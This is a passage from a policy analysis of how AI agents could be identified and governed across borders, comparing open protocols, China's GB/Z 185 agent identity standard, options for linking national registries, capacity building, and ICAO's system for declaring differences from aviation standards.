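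Supporters reply that the companies have given up control. Google promised a "level playing field" when it donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, and more than 150 organizations now back the protocol, including direct competitors. The best support for this reply comes from China, where Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to phone assistants. Both companies judged a protocol from Google safe enough to build on, despite the rivalry between China and the United States.

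Huawei could write its own protocol if A2A changed in a way it disliked, but a small developer in Nairobi could not and has to adapt to whatever changes the maintainers make. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format, so programs written for the previous version could no longer read new messages. The official JavaScript development kit did not reach a full 1.0 release until four months after the specification. The maintainers have added a compatibility mode to ease the change, and the MCP project has adopted a formal policy for retiring old features. These measures help developers keep up but do not give them a say in what changes. Having a say depends partly on being able to afford to attend standards meetings.

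Control could also concentrate in the companies that check signatures. A website can hand this work to a proxy, a service that filters its incoming traffic. Cloudflare, where one of the draft's authors works, is a major proxy provider. A proxy or website would probably use a list of trusted agents. In the June 2026 version of their draft, Meunier and Major noted that a public list of keys raises a governance problem, because someone has to decide who gets onto it. A developer from a small market could sign every request correctly and still find that most large websites block its agent. The IETF group's charter addresses this risk by instructing the group to avoid bottlenecks and consider the effects on the openness of the web.

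### A valid signature does not show good conduct

Dishonest agents can sign requests too. A ticket tout could register five hundred domains, publish a key on each and send five hundred valid signatures to the seller in Lisbon. If the seller blocks one domain, the tout can replace it. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognize them.

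Even so, a stable identifier lets honest companies build a reputation they would not want to lose. A seller can keep a record for each domain, give generous limits to those with a good history and allow newcomers only two tickets. The tout's new domains would then be much less useful, but so would the first domain of an honest startup in Nairobi that has no history with sellers abroad. A government license or a certificate from a payment network could help such a company show sooner that it can be trusted.

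The payment companies' plans for certification and monitoring are meant to fill this gap, but private ratings create new problems. According to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*, Ant pairs its open-source protocol with a proprietary trust rating that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. Developers can read the protocol, but if the rating's method stays private, a company whose agent scores low may not know what to fix. All such schemes also depend on reliable tests of how agents behave, and identifiers cannot solve the difficulties of testing.

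### No one has to adopt or disclose

States must notify ICAO when their practices differ from its standards, but companies have no similar duty when they depart from an open protocol. A company can ignore MCP, A2A and Web Bot Auth, or adopt half of one without telling anyone. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a website can conclude nothing from a missing signature. The sender might be a person, an honest agent whose developer has not heard of the protocol, or a tout.

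Supporters would answer that commercial pressure encourages compliance. A seller can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, and if enough large sellers do so, agents that cannot sign will lose business. Technical departures from a protocol also tend to be noticed quickly because the software stops working, and both MCP and A2A have conformance tests that catch many of them earlier. This reply is convincing for message formats but much weaker for duties whose neglect causes no visible failure. If an agent's deployer keeps no record of its purchases, every sale still goes through, and the omission is noticed only when an investigator asks for the record.

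Shikiar's own history of payment cards shows how slowly commercial pressure can work. Magnetic-stripe cards had no security for individual transactions, and by 2014 fraud losses on American cards had passed $16 billion. The American industry moved to chip cards only then, years after the rest of the world. A better standard was available throughout, but the companies that would have paid for new cards and terminals had too little reason to hurry.

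Perhaps for that reason, Shikiar does not want to leave the work to industry alone. The World Economic Forum article calls on governments, standards bodies and companies to work together. One of its precedents is Strong Customer Authentication, a European mandate that customers confirm many electronic payments in two ways. China has gone further toward state control, with identity codes for agents.

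Open protocols can reach a country long before its government is ready. But a seller left with failed payments and an abandoned domain would still need a government's help to find the owner.

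## The case for national systems that are linked later

A national register of agents would give the seller in Lisbon somewhere to look for that owner. If Kenya required deployers to register their agents, the seller could ask the Kenyan registry which company was behind the failed payments, and a Kenyan court could order that company to pay. Supporters of national systems want each state to build a register under its own law and later negotiate links to other states' registers.

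Supporters of national systems doubt that governments will accept much else. Whoever issues an agent's identifier can usually suspend or revoke it. If a hospital in Mombasa ordered medicines through agents that a foreign registry had approved, a foreign court, a sanctions office or a dispute over fees could stop the orders. States have long guarded similar powers over airspace and digital ID.

Supporters also argue that diplomats who wrote the rules now would be guessing, because there is very little experience of registering software agents on a large scale. Officials running a national system would learn how often companies register the same agent twice, how long staff need to check an application, and how quickly a revoked identifier stops working. A government can also correct its own guidance without waiting for other states to agree.

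### What China's standards cover

China offers the fullest example so far. In June 2026 its government announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on connecting AI agents. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a state standards institute organized more than 70 companies to write the series. The ministry argues that open protocols such as MCP and A2A lack international consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs.

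Part 1 of the series sets out the architecture, which has five domains: users, agents, identity services, interconnection services (such as discovery and message routing), and access to outside tools and resources. Suppose a user in Shanghai asks an agent to buy a ticket for a concert in Chengdu. Part 2 specifies the agent's identity code, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts and the credentials the agent uses to prove that the code is its own. The seller's agent uses the format in Part 4 to describe what it can do, and the buyer's agent finds it through the process in Part 5. The two agents must authenticate each other before they do business. Part 6 covers their exchange, which can be one-to-one, in a group or a mixture, and Part 7 covers calls to external tools, such as a payment service.

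Much of Parts 4 to 7 serves the same functions as A2A and MCP. Parts 2 and 3 depart further from those protocols by having companies establish their agents' identities through a registration body.

In China's numbering system, GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z guidance, so a company that ignores GB/Z 185 breaks no law. However, SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that China's standards agency plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot organizations have tested it and given enough feedback. In fast-moving fields, the agency publishes guidance first to build consensus among companies early. Companies that expect a mandate have good reason to comply before it takes effect.

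### Who issues the identity code

A company must get its agent's code from an identity registration service provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account, allocates the code and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology describes the code as hierarchical and unique to each agent.

A related proposal gives an idea of what such a code might contain. In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications published a draft through the IETF, *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*. Their design has nearly the same five domains and the same three modes of interaction as the national series. Their code may include the registration center, the agent's provider, serial numbers for the agent and for one running instance of it, and a check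 code, though the official layout may differ.

A seller could tell from a code like this which center registered the agent and which company provides it. That is a much better starting point than a web domain when a payment fails. But the code has no field for the user, so the seller would need separate proof that someone in Shanghai had authorized the purchase.

The instance number deals with a problem that physical machines don't have. China is also giving humanoid robots 29-digit identity codes. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that anyone who meets a robot in the street can scan its code to see the manufacturer, model and production date. More than 28,000 robots already have a code, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. But a factory builds each robot once, while a company can start a thousand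 copies of an agent in a minute. The registry could not keep up if every copy needed its own application, and if all the copies shared one code, the seller could not tell which one had bought the ticket. A registry could avoid both problems by checking the agent once and letting the provider number the copies.

### What the first codes show

By late July 2026, China had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, according to a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026).

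The speed of this national effort supports the practical argument. According to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, more than 80 organizations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at a conference in 2025. That December, 27 organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became the first to pilot the protocols. The first codes followed about seven months later, before the ITU's focus group first met.

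It is harder to tell what China has learned. The software company Inspur says it has confirmed in real business settings that the standard works, but Inspur also helped write the standard. Figures on duplicate codes, failed checks or the cost of registration do not seem to be public. Two thousand agents in selected industries are also a limited test of a system meant for a whole economy. The strongest argument for national systems is that they produce evidence, so it matters a great deal whether governments share it.

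China has not settled on one design either. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a separate trust layer that has its own identifiers and would work alongside existing agent protocols. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Governed Resource Identity and Discovery Architecture for OpenAgenet*, extend the idea to tools, MCP servers and other resources that agents use. They work at CAICT, a research institute under the same ministry that guided GB/Z 185. Huawei helped develop the national series but also uses A2A. Chinese companies may have to link several systems at home before their government links any of them to systems abroad.

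Other governments have asked for much less. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not give each agent a code. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and mainly leaves each organization to manage the identities of its own agents. A seller could check a Chinese agent with a registration body, but would depend largely on a company's own records to check its agent if the company follows only the Singaporean guidance.

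### How states could link their systems

Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own register and accepts identifiers from registers it trusts. Liu and colleagues include a component for this that keeps a list of trusted domains and can limit which outside agents appear in a search. Electronic passports work similarly, since a border post can check another country's signature on a passport if it holds that country's public key.

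Recognition protects sovereignty well but demands a lot from a weaker partner. Kenya would need a working register, staff to verify companies, and a service where foreign sellers can check at any hour whether an identifier is still valid. It would then have to convince Portugal that its checks are reliable, and either find people who could examine Portugal's checks or take them on trust. *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration* (Cui, 2026) lists policy harmonization among the problems to solve, alongside identity and secure communication. Two registers can have identical data formats but different criteria for what counts as a verified company. And if states recognize each other in pairs, small administrations face the many bilateral agreements that a common standard was supposed to spare them.

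A gateway is a service that translates one system's identifiers and messages into another's, which can spare states from changing their formats. The *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) includes adapters that map its own records to MCP, A2A and another agent protocol. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, led by a China Telecom engineer, in which gateways also register and authenticate agents.

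The weaker partner needs little equipment of its own, because the gateway's operator does most of the technical work. But a gateway can only translate checks that someone has made. If nobody in Nairobi verified the company behind an agent, a gateway could still turn the agent's entry into a correctly formatted credential, and the seller in Lisbon might trust it more than it deserved. Translation also invalidates a signature if the gateway rewrites the part of the message it covers, so the seller has to rely on the gateway's own signature instead. The operator may be able to read the traffic, and it can block a country's agents or raise its prices. A state that depends on a single gateway abroad therefore loses much of the control that its own register was meant to provide.

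With a shared root of trust, all the registries depend on one authority. The root signs Kenya's key, Kenya's registry signs the agent's credential, and any seller with the root's public key can check the whole chain. *ACPs* (2025) describes a tree of registration servers under a root server. *InterSAGE* (2026) is more centralized, with a global registry that signs each agent's identity card directly.

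A global registry requires the least work from a weak administration, which joins once and may not need its own register if the global one signs every card. But the country also gives up the most control. Whoever holds the root key could cut off a whole country by withdrawing one signature. An InterSAGE card also sets the maximum permissions its agent may ever have, so the global registry could end up deciding whether Kenyan agents may make payments. OpenAgenet gives a governing committee a role alongside its root, which might reassure small states if they had seats on the committee. American oversight of the root of the internet's domain name system ended only in 2016, after governments had argued over it for years, and an authority over software that spends money would be even more contentious.

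Gateways seem the most likely way to link national systems in the near future, since companies can build them without waiting for governments to agree. Mutual recognition is better in the long term for states that can afford it, because each can still investigate and suspend its own agents. But many of the states whose sovereignty national systems are meant to protect cannot afford it.

### Countries that have to import a system

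The main weakness of the national approach is that a state with a handful of technical officials will probably import a system rather than build one. China can organize dozens of companies to write a standard and find 27 organizations to test it, and it is preparing to supply a system to other states. It released an English translation of GB/Z 185 at its World AI Conference in 2026. Russian and Arabic versions are to follow, and China intends to promote the series through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), as 蔡 reports. China already has a channel for this in the standards forums it held with ASEAN in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to *“一带一路”10周年标准化成果报告*, an official review of standards work under the Belt and Road Initiative.

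A state's dependence on foreign suppliers is determined mostly by what it imports. Copying the text of a standard creates little dependence, because the state can amend its copy and appoint its own registration bodies. If it buys the software for a register, it needs the supplier for repairs and security updates. If a foreign company runs the register, that company holds the list of the country's agents, can suspend any of them, and answers to the courts of its own country. Leaving that company's register would also be expensive. Liu and colleagues describe a layout in which the code can include the registration center, so a state that moved to a new center might have to replace its codes and ask every foreign partner to update its records.

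Countries that import nothing would still be affected. SESEC warns that if China makes the code mandatory, every agent operating there may need an identifier that meets Chinese standards. A large European company could manage the extra registration, but a developer in Nairobi would face another application, perhaps in another language, for each foreign market with its own register. If all 193 ICAO members required registration, selling everywhere would take 193 applications. Mutual recognition would remove most of this work, but large markets have less reason to agree to it quickly, since foreign developers will register anyway to reach their customers.

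National systems can also shape later international standards. SESEC considers it highly likely that China will develop its protocols at home and then propose them to the ITU and to ISO and IEC, the two other main international standards bodies. A government that already has a finished text and thousands of registered agents has a strong position when negotiating the international standard, while a government that waited for that standard may find the important choices already made.

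Supporters can answer that the alternatives also create dependence, either on American companies or on the major powers that would draft a treaty. If China, Europe and the United States all offered workable systems, a small state could at least bargain among them. That reply is fair as long as the state can switch systems later. To be able to switch, it should hold its own signing keys, keep a complete copy of its register, and insist on identifiers that remain valid after a change of supplier.

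A country that copied GB/Z 185 word for word would still need people to verify applicants and guard the keys. If it had no such people, the supplier's staff would do this work.

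## The case for building capacity before imposing obligations

Supporters of a capacity-first approach want a state to have the specialists it needs before it takes on any duty to supervise AI agents. They object to uniform duties mostly because of the staff required. If a standard required every state to check agent identifiers around the clock, a large administration would give the job to an existing department. A small one might have to take its only two cryptography specialists off the national ID system, and it would probably have had no part in writing the requirement.

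ICAO has accepted part of this argument. In 2014 it launched a campaign to help states apply its Standards, and ICAO's *No Country Left Behind* page now describes the campaign as a strategic goal for 2026 to 2050. ICAO promises to "help overcome resource limitations" in areas such as infrastructure, finance and training, especially in developing countries. According to Uniting Aviation's *When it comes to aviation safety no country can be left behind*, ICAO's Council also wanted developed countries to give more comprehensive help. But the campaign does not suspend any Standard while states build capacity, so a state waiting for a training course still has to comply or notify a difference.

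Developing countries have asked for help and acknowledged receiving it. In its *Update and Progress Report on Papua New Guinea at COSCAP Southeast Asia*, Papua New Guinea's aviation regulator, CASA PNG, thanks South Korea, Australia, Singapore's aviation authority and the Asian Development Bank for "invaluable assistance" and credits Korean software with helping it answer ICAO's official letters. ATC News' *Twenty-two countries support ICAO Call to Action on priorities for global aviation* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Marrakech that year pledged to fund aviation adequately and strengthen institutions.

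*No Country Left Behind and ICAO's Leadership Role in Air Transport*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, argues that the campaign covers only the technical annexes and the audits, while ICAO's responsibility to its members is wider. Agent standards could face the same criticism. A program that only taught Kenyan officials to answer queries about identifiers would help sellers in Lisbon at least as much as developers in Nairobi.

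### What a state needs to apply an agent standard

Suppose the agent from Nairobi buys forty tickets with a stolen payment credential, and the seller in Lisbon asks Kenya for help. The request is useful only if the networks work at both ends. The ITU estimates that in 2025 more than nine in ten people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with about a quarter in low-income countries. Kenya also needs a registry or another trust service that has verified the company behind the agent and can revoke its credential. It needs an incident team that can respond at night, preserve evidence and warn other sellers.

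If a company says its agent always asks before spending money, someone has to test that claim. Testing agents takes computing power and specialists whom private companies also want to hire. The ITU's Digital Financial Services Security Lab, described in the agency's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, already tests mobile payment services for regulators in emerging economies and advises them on security. A shared laboratory could do the same for agents.

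The agent's deployer may also be a foreign company with no office or bank account in Kenya. Kenya would then need legal power to demand records from the company and a way to enforce that demand. Any country can threaten to shut the company out of its market, but if the market is small, the company might leave rather than comply.

Nobody audits states on these five capacities for agents, so it is hard to say how many have them all. One of the five, qualified technical staff, is still scarce in aviation after decades of common standards. States scored 63 percent on average for it in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, covering 2022 to 2024.

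### Who takes part in writing standards

*Resolution 44*, which ITU members revised in New Delhi in 2024, divides the gap between developing and developed countries into five parts: voluntary standards, mandatory technical regulations, conformity assessment (checking that products meet a standard), skilled people, and effective participation in the ITU's work. It acknowledges that more developing countries now take part in study groups, but often only at the final approval and implementation stages.

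By the approval stage, it is late to change a standard's design. Suppose a draft requires a live query to a registry for every purchase. A delegate from a country with frequent power cuts could have argued early on for credentials that sellers can check offline, but at this stage can do little except object to the whole text.

The June 2026 meeting of Study Group 17, the ITU's security committee, gives some idea of the imbalance. Experts from 60 countries attended, less than a third of the ITU's 194 member states, according to Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*. South Korea's science ministry said it had secured approval for 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity. Approval only allows drafting to begin, and a state may skip a meeting because it has other priorities. Still, whoever proposes a project usually writes the first draft,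 and delegates who join later mostly amend it.

StandICT.eu describes a South Korean program in which graduate students help draft proposals and attend standards meetings as part of their research. A country that has trained students this way for several years can send delegates who know both the subject and the procedure.

The imbalance goes beyond the ITU. *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, an article from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, cites the World Development Report 2025 on the underrepresentation of low- and middle-income countries in digital standards work, particularly in fast-moving fields. INDICO-Global (2026), which published the same article, warns that absent countries "effectively accept rules they did not help shape". The IETF has individual participants rather than national delegations, so an engineer in Nairobi can join without asking a ministry, but nobody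 is responsible for noticing when Kenya has no participants.

The ITU's main remedy is its Bridging the Standardization Gap program, which trains delegates in how to make standards, helps countries apply them, develops specialists and raises money. But its fellowships for delegates from developing countries cover only travel or daily expenses, not both, so a delegate's government or employer has to pay the rest. The delegate's country must also be up to date with its payments to the ITU, which could exclude some of the states most in need.

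Language is another obstacle. The ITU machine-translates formal meeting documents into its six official languages, but it normally provides interpreters only for closing plenary sessions. It reasonably explains that study groups make most of their decisions there. Yet developing countries are already better represented at final approval than in drafting, so interpreters would help them more during drafting.

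### How small states share aviation inspectors

States have long pooled scarce aviation staff. Regional safety oversight organizations let several states share inspectors and other specialists. ICAO lists fifteen such organizations and looser cooperation programs on a platform where they exchange experience.

ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) explains why states need regional oversight bodies. ICAO's audits found that states most often fail at oversight because they lack money and qualified people. A country with little air traffic may not collect enough in fees to support a regulator, or have enough work for a full-time expert. Several neighbors together can employ that expert full-time. They can also adopt similar rules, so that inspectors don't have to learn a different set for each country.

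A state remains responsible under the Chicago Convention for tasks it delegates to a regional body, such as inspecting an airline before it receives a certificate. The state must keep enough expertise of its own to monitor the body's work, which is hard for a state that joined because it had no experts.

The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority serves six small island states, including Grenada, Dominica and Saint Lucia. Ratajczyk describes it as the only case where members have delegated almost all their safety functions, which in effect makes it a single aviation authority for all six.

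The six states also share the authority's bad ratings. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the authority and made 14 recommendations. By May 2020 the region had fully addressed 11 of them, Caribbean News Global reported, but the other three required changes in legislation. That month FAA (2020) announced it had put the whole group in Category 2, its rating for oversight that falls short of ICAO's standards. Their airlines could keep existing services to the United States but not start new ones.

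Recovery has been slow. In March 2025, it still depended on the members passing the necessary laws, according to Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (2025). FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed all six in Category 2 that April. The authority's director-general, Anthony Whittier, later said the main regulatory reforms were complete and two FAA visits remained, as Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing* reports. ICAO, which is helping the authority, still lists a return to Category 1 among its goals. The six states had pooled their inspectors, but each still had to pass its own laws, and some of the last problems could be fixed only through legislation.

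The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) does much less for its ten members, which range from Papua New Guinea to Niue. They hire it under service agreements, mainly to inspect airlines, airports and other operators. Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* reports that it completed 519 audit workdays in 2019, 239 in 2020 and 683 in 2021. For 2024, PASO reports 568 days of oversight, or about 57 per member. That is useful for countries that might otherwise have had very little oversight, although the number of days does not measure the quality of the inspections.

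PASO is weaker than those numbers suggest. The Asian Development Bank, which helped set it up, judged its early management weak (*Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, ICAO (2026) notes that PASO contracts its technical experts instead of employing them. It has no process for assuring members that those experts are competent, and the members don't ask for one. Most Pacific island states also have laws that prevent them from delegating some oversight functions to a regional body. An amended treaty meant to strengthen PASO has not entered into force because too few states have ratified it.

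ICAO has a plan to fix this by 2030 for about $13 million. More than $8 million would go to training, mostly to set up a regional training center. The plan budgets $400,000 for reforming the members' aviation laws and operating regulations, and nothing for ratifying the treaty. Donors can fund a training center much more easily than they can persuade ten legislatures to pass a law, but ICAO rates delay in the legal reforms as a high risk because other parts of the plan depend on them.

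The Pacific also shows the limits of copying another state's rules. Many island states use New Zealand's or American aviation rules, often without amendment. When ICAO changes an annex, the copies may not be updated, and ICAO blames this practice for some of the islands' compliance problems. Agent protocols change faster than aviation annexes, so copied agent rules would go out of date sooner.

A regional body for agents would probably divide the work as follows.

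| Capacity | What neighbors could share | What each state would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Backup hosting outside the country | Extend reliable networks to its own users |
| Registry or trust service | Servers, key storage and night staff | Decide who may register and hear appeals |
| Testing body | Laboratory, specialists and computing power | Decide what happens to an agent that fails |
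| Incident team | Night cover and technical analysis | Give the team access to evidence and act on its warnings |
| Power over foreign providers | Joint negotiations with large companies | Pass the law and enforce orders in court |

Testing looks most promising to share, because an agent runs the same software in Nairobi and Kampala, so a result from a laboratory in one country is useful in all the others. Airport inspections are harder to share because an inspector has to visit each airport. Laws are the hardest to share. If Kenya's law did not recognize the regional registry's decisions, a company could challenge the suspension of its agent in a Kenyan court and might win.

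### The cost of waiting, and duties in phases

Opponents of the capacity-first approach point out that gaps in one state's oversight harm people elsewhere. In aviation, for example, passengers from other countries fly on aircraft supervised by states with weak oversight. ICAO reports a strong correlation between states' oversight capabilities and their accident rates. But states with weak oversight often have other problems, such as poor infrastructure, so the correlation does not show how many accidents better oversight would prevent.

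Weak supervision of agents could spread harm across borders, because an agent can reach sellers anywhere from a single server. Tanner's *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable* mentions agents that impersonate people or organizations and take unauthorized actions across connected systems. If one country had no duty to verify deployers for ten years, ticket touts would have a good reason to register there.

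The exemption might not protect the country that received it. A grace period binds governments, but a seller in Lisbon could still refuse to deal with the country's agents. If sellers could not tell honest agents from those run by touts, many would block both. A developer in Nairobi could then lose foreign customers because of a concession meant to help Kenya.

More time also does not guarantee that a state will become ready. ICAO made recommendations for the Pacific islands in 2019, and seven years later it called progress on many of them uneven. In fairness to the capacity-first view, pressure did not produce quick results in the Caribbean either, where the six states had lost the chance to open new American routes.

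One compromise is to phase in duties, starting with the least expensive. ICAO recommends something similar for new regional bodies, which often begin by harmonizing flight safety rules and related oversight, then add areas such as airports and air navigation as their funding and skills grow. For accident investigation in the Pacific, ICAO proposes that states first arrange to use investigators from countries that already have them, and only later consider a regional agency.

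The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures and took effect in 2017, links some duties to assistance. Each developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three groups: those it applies from the start, those it applies after a transition period, and those for which it needs both time and assistance. The third group also puts some pressure on donors, who cannot expect compliance if the assistance isn't provided.

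For agents, every state could begin by naming a contact point and publishing a list of the checks it cannot yet perform, which would take only a few officials. A national or shared registry could follow after two or three years. Duties to test agents or pursue foreign providers could wait until the state had received the help it was promised. Some duties would be too urgent to delay for long. A thief with a stolen signing key can use it anywhere within minutes, so any state that issues credentials should be able to revoke them from the day it starts issuing them.

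States might exaggerate their needs to postpone expensive duties, and donors might promise help but provide too little, so a third party would have to judge when each duty begins. The phases should also apply to governments but not automatically to companies, because a multinational that offers agents in Kenya can draw on the same engineers and lawyers as it does in Portugal and can keep the same records in both countries from the start.

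## Do declared exceptions keep a common standard usable?

If states took on duties in phases, many would have unmet duties for years, and a seller in Lisbon would need to know which checks each country could not yet perform. ICAO's members have had to declare gaps like these since the 1940s. Their record suggests that a common standard can remain usable with many exceptions as long as someone reads them, though undeclared gaps are a bigger problem.

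### From adoption to the pilot's handbook

Before the ICAO Council votes on a Standard, ICAO sends the draft to member states for comment. Even rich countries don't always reply. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), twelve EU members answered a draft on flight recorders by repeating the analysis of the EU's aviation safety agency, and the other EU members did not answer.

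Once the Council has adopted the text, ICAO sends every government a formal notice called a state letter. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker, 2018) lists its three attachments: a note on how to notify differences, a form for disapproval, and a form for reporting compliance or differences. States use the disapproval form to vote under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, and that vote can block an amendment for everyone. The differences form, which comes under Article 38, affects only the state that sends it and doesn't require any other state's agreement.

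Article 38 covers a state that finds it "impracticable to comply", one that has not brought its rules into line after an amendment, and one that "deems it necessary" to have different rules. ICAO cannot reject a state's reason. The article gives states sixty days from the adoption of an amendment to notify a difference, but ICAO allows longer in practice, as with the aerodrome amendment of March 2022, when the deadline was almost seven months after adoption. The duty to notify applies only to Standards, though ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) notes that the Assembly has urged states to report departures from Recommended Practices as well.

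ICAO's *Guidance for the transposition of SARPs* (2026) explains that each notification of differences must cover the whole annex, including differences the state reported years ago that still exist. States also have to consider whether they have the equipment, staff and enforcement that a Standard needs. For example, a government that copied a rule on weather reports into its law but had no instruments at its airports would have to declare a difference.

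States used to file differences on paper, which ICAO describes as laborious and slow. In 2011 it introduced the Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD) system and loaded it with data that 153 states had already submitted for safety audits. For each provision, an official records whether the state complies, cites the national rule and describes any difference. The system sorts differences into three categories. The examples below come from the list of differences by Airservices Australia (2026), the country's air traffic control provider.

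| Category | Meaning | Australian example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stricter than the Standard | Some pilot ratings require flight instruction as well as proof of skill and knowledge |
| B | Different in character, or compliance by other means | A general privacy law, not an aviation law, protects pilots' medical records |
| C | Less protective, partly implemented or not implemented | No upper age limit applies to commercial pilots |

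Pilots and airlines usually look up a state's differences from ICAO standards in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook for flying in its airspace. ICAO requires states to list their significant differences there, meaning those that matter to the people who operate flights. HungaroControl (2023), which runs Hungary's air traffic control, marks each entry in its list as A, B, C or "Significant Difference".

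These lists can be very long. The American list, FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures*, has more than 325,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* says that Australia publishes its list only on a website, not in the handbook, because the list concerns "a small number of users" and publishing it this way costs the industry less. A specialist in an airline's office can search such a list for one rule, but a pilot preparing for tomorrow's flight is unlikely to read it.

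### A stricter rule and a weaker one

ICAO's licensing annex lets states allow an approved repair company to appoint unlicensed staff to certify its work. In the FAA list, the United States declares that it does not allow this on its territory. A foreign airline that has an aircraft repaired in Chicago loses nothing by this, because the person who certifies the work has a license that ICAO does not require. Any extra cost falls first on American repair companies. Other stricter rules do affect foreign airlines, such as a requirement for equipment that their aircraft don't carry.

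Some states have weaker rules than ICAO's age limit for pilots. Under ICAO's Standard, pilots must stop flying international commercial flights at 60 if they fly alone and at 65 if the aircraft has more than one pilot. Australia has no age limit but gives commercial pilots over 60 extra medical and flight checks. New Zealand's regulator, CAA New Zealand, says the country filed a difference because its Human Rights Act prohibits age discrimination in employment.

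Suppose a 66-year-old captain wants to fly passengers from Auckland to Sydney. Article 39 of the Chicago Convention requires the captain's license to state which part of the Standard the captain does not meet. Article 40 requires permission from every foreign state the captain flies into or over. A notified difference can count as permission, and Australia and New Zealand have both filed one, so the flight can normally go ahead. But if the flight plan names a backup airport in a third country that applies the age limit, the airline may need a younger captain.

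OPSGROUP, an information service for flight operators, says that the strictest state involved decides whether a flight with a captain over 65 can operate. Airlines can use the exception because their staff check the rules of every state on the route and few of their captains are over 65. A company whose agents made a million purchases a day could not check the rules for each one by hand.

Exceptions can also provide evidence for changing a standard. Canada's *Levering Technology and Oversight Activities to Assess Pilot Age Limit* (2024) argued at an ICAO conference that many countries had safely allowed older pilots on domestic flights, and asked ICAO to survey its members on pilots' health and performance. The co-sponsors included Australia, New Zealand and IATA, the airlines' trade association, which had earlier complained that age limits make it harder to find enough pilots. ICAO would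 have much less evidence if every state had applied the same limit to domestic flights, though experience from those flights doesn't prove that the limit is unnecessary on long international ones.

### What silence means

Thaker describes ICAO's Standards as having "a conditional binding force". A Standard binds each state except where that state has notified a difference. A state that has notified no differences is therefore legally required to comply in full. In practice, it may comply, know that it falls short but prefer not to admit it, or never have compared its rules with the annex.

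When a country hasn't filed a difference from a standard, other governments can't easily tell whether it follows that standard. CAA New Zealand warns that it "may not know" whether another country lets pilots over 65 fly internationally unless that country has filed a difference or made a formal agreement with New Zealand. It tells foreign airlines to ask the regulator that issued the pilot's license.

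Thaker reported that fewer than 50 states answered ICAO's letters on amendments to Annex 9, which covers border formalities. As a result, ICAO did not know to what extent many states had implemented most of the annex.

States answered more often when ICAO asked about a specific Standard. In December 2012 it wrote to them about a Standard requiring passports that machines cannot read to expire before 24 November 2015. By late 2017, 164 of 191 members had replied. Seventeen of them admitted missing the deadline, and most of those gave the number of old passports still in circulation. Nepal, for example, reported 1.5 million, which would remain valid until 2020.

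However, those answers took almost five years to collect. A July 2017 letter about Interpol's database of stolen passports had received only 64 replies after three months, so the longer wait may explain part of the difference. Agent standards could still use the same method, because a question like "Can foreign sellers check your identifiers at night?" is much easier to answer than a form that covers a whole annex.

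### How well states declare their differences

The foreword to ICAO's 2019 manual (Doc 10055) reports that more than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. That figure is probably several years older than the manual, because ICAO presented a study of the problem to its Assembly in 2013. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, covering 2022 to 2024, found that over 60 percent of audited states had an effective system. The older figure also draws on security audits, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the improvement seems too large for that to explain all of it.

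The information still often fails to reach flight crews. The same report found that 80 percent of states had difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the handbook. To judge whether a difference is significant, a state has to work out what it means for a foreign crew, which takes more expertise than comparing two texts.

ICAO attributes the difficulty to too few trained staff, complicated or badly worded Standards, and the problem of judging how far national practice complies. Some states have procedures that leave out the relevant technical or legal experts or set unrealistic deadlines. Others have good procedures but nobody to carry them out. Among states that adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere, 35 percent have no thorough process for updating them when ICAO amends an annex, so each amendment can create a difference that nobody in the country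 has noticed.

ICAO's own guidance was partly to blame. According to a paper for its Assembly, ICAO's documents needed to be clearer and more consistent about what counts as a difference or a significant difference. The problem is not confined to poor states. In July 2025, ECAC (2025), a European intergovernmental aviation body, held a workshop to help officials from 15 of its members complete their EFOD entries for Annex 9. The officials discussed how to identify differences across all the departments and agencies responsible for the rules.

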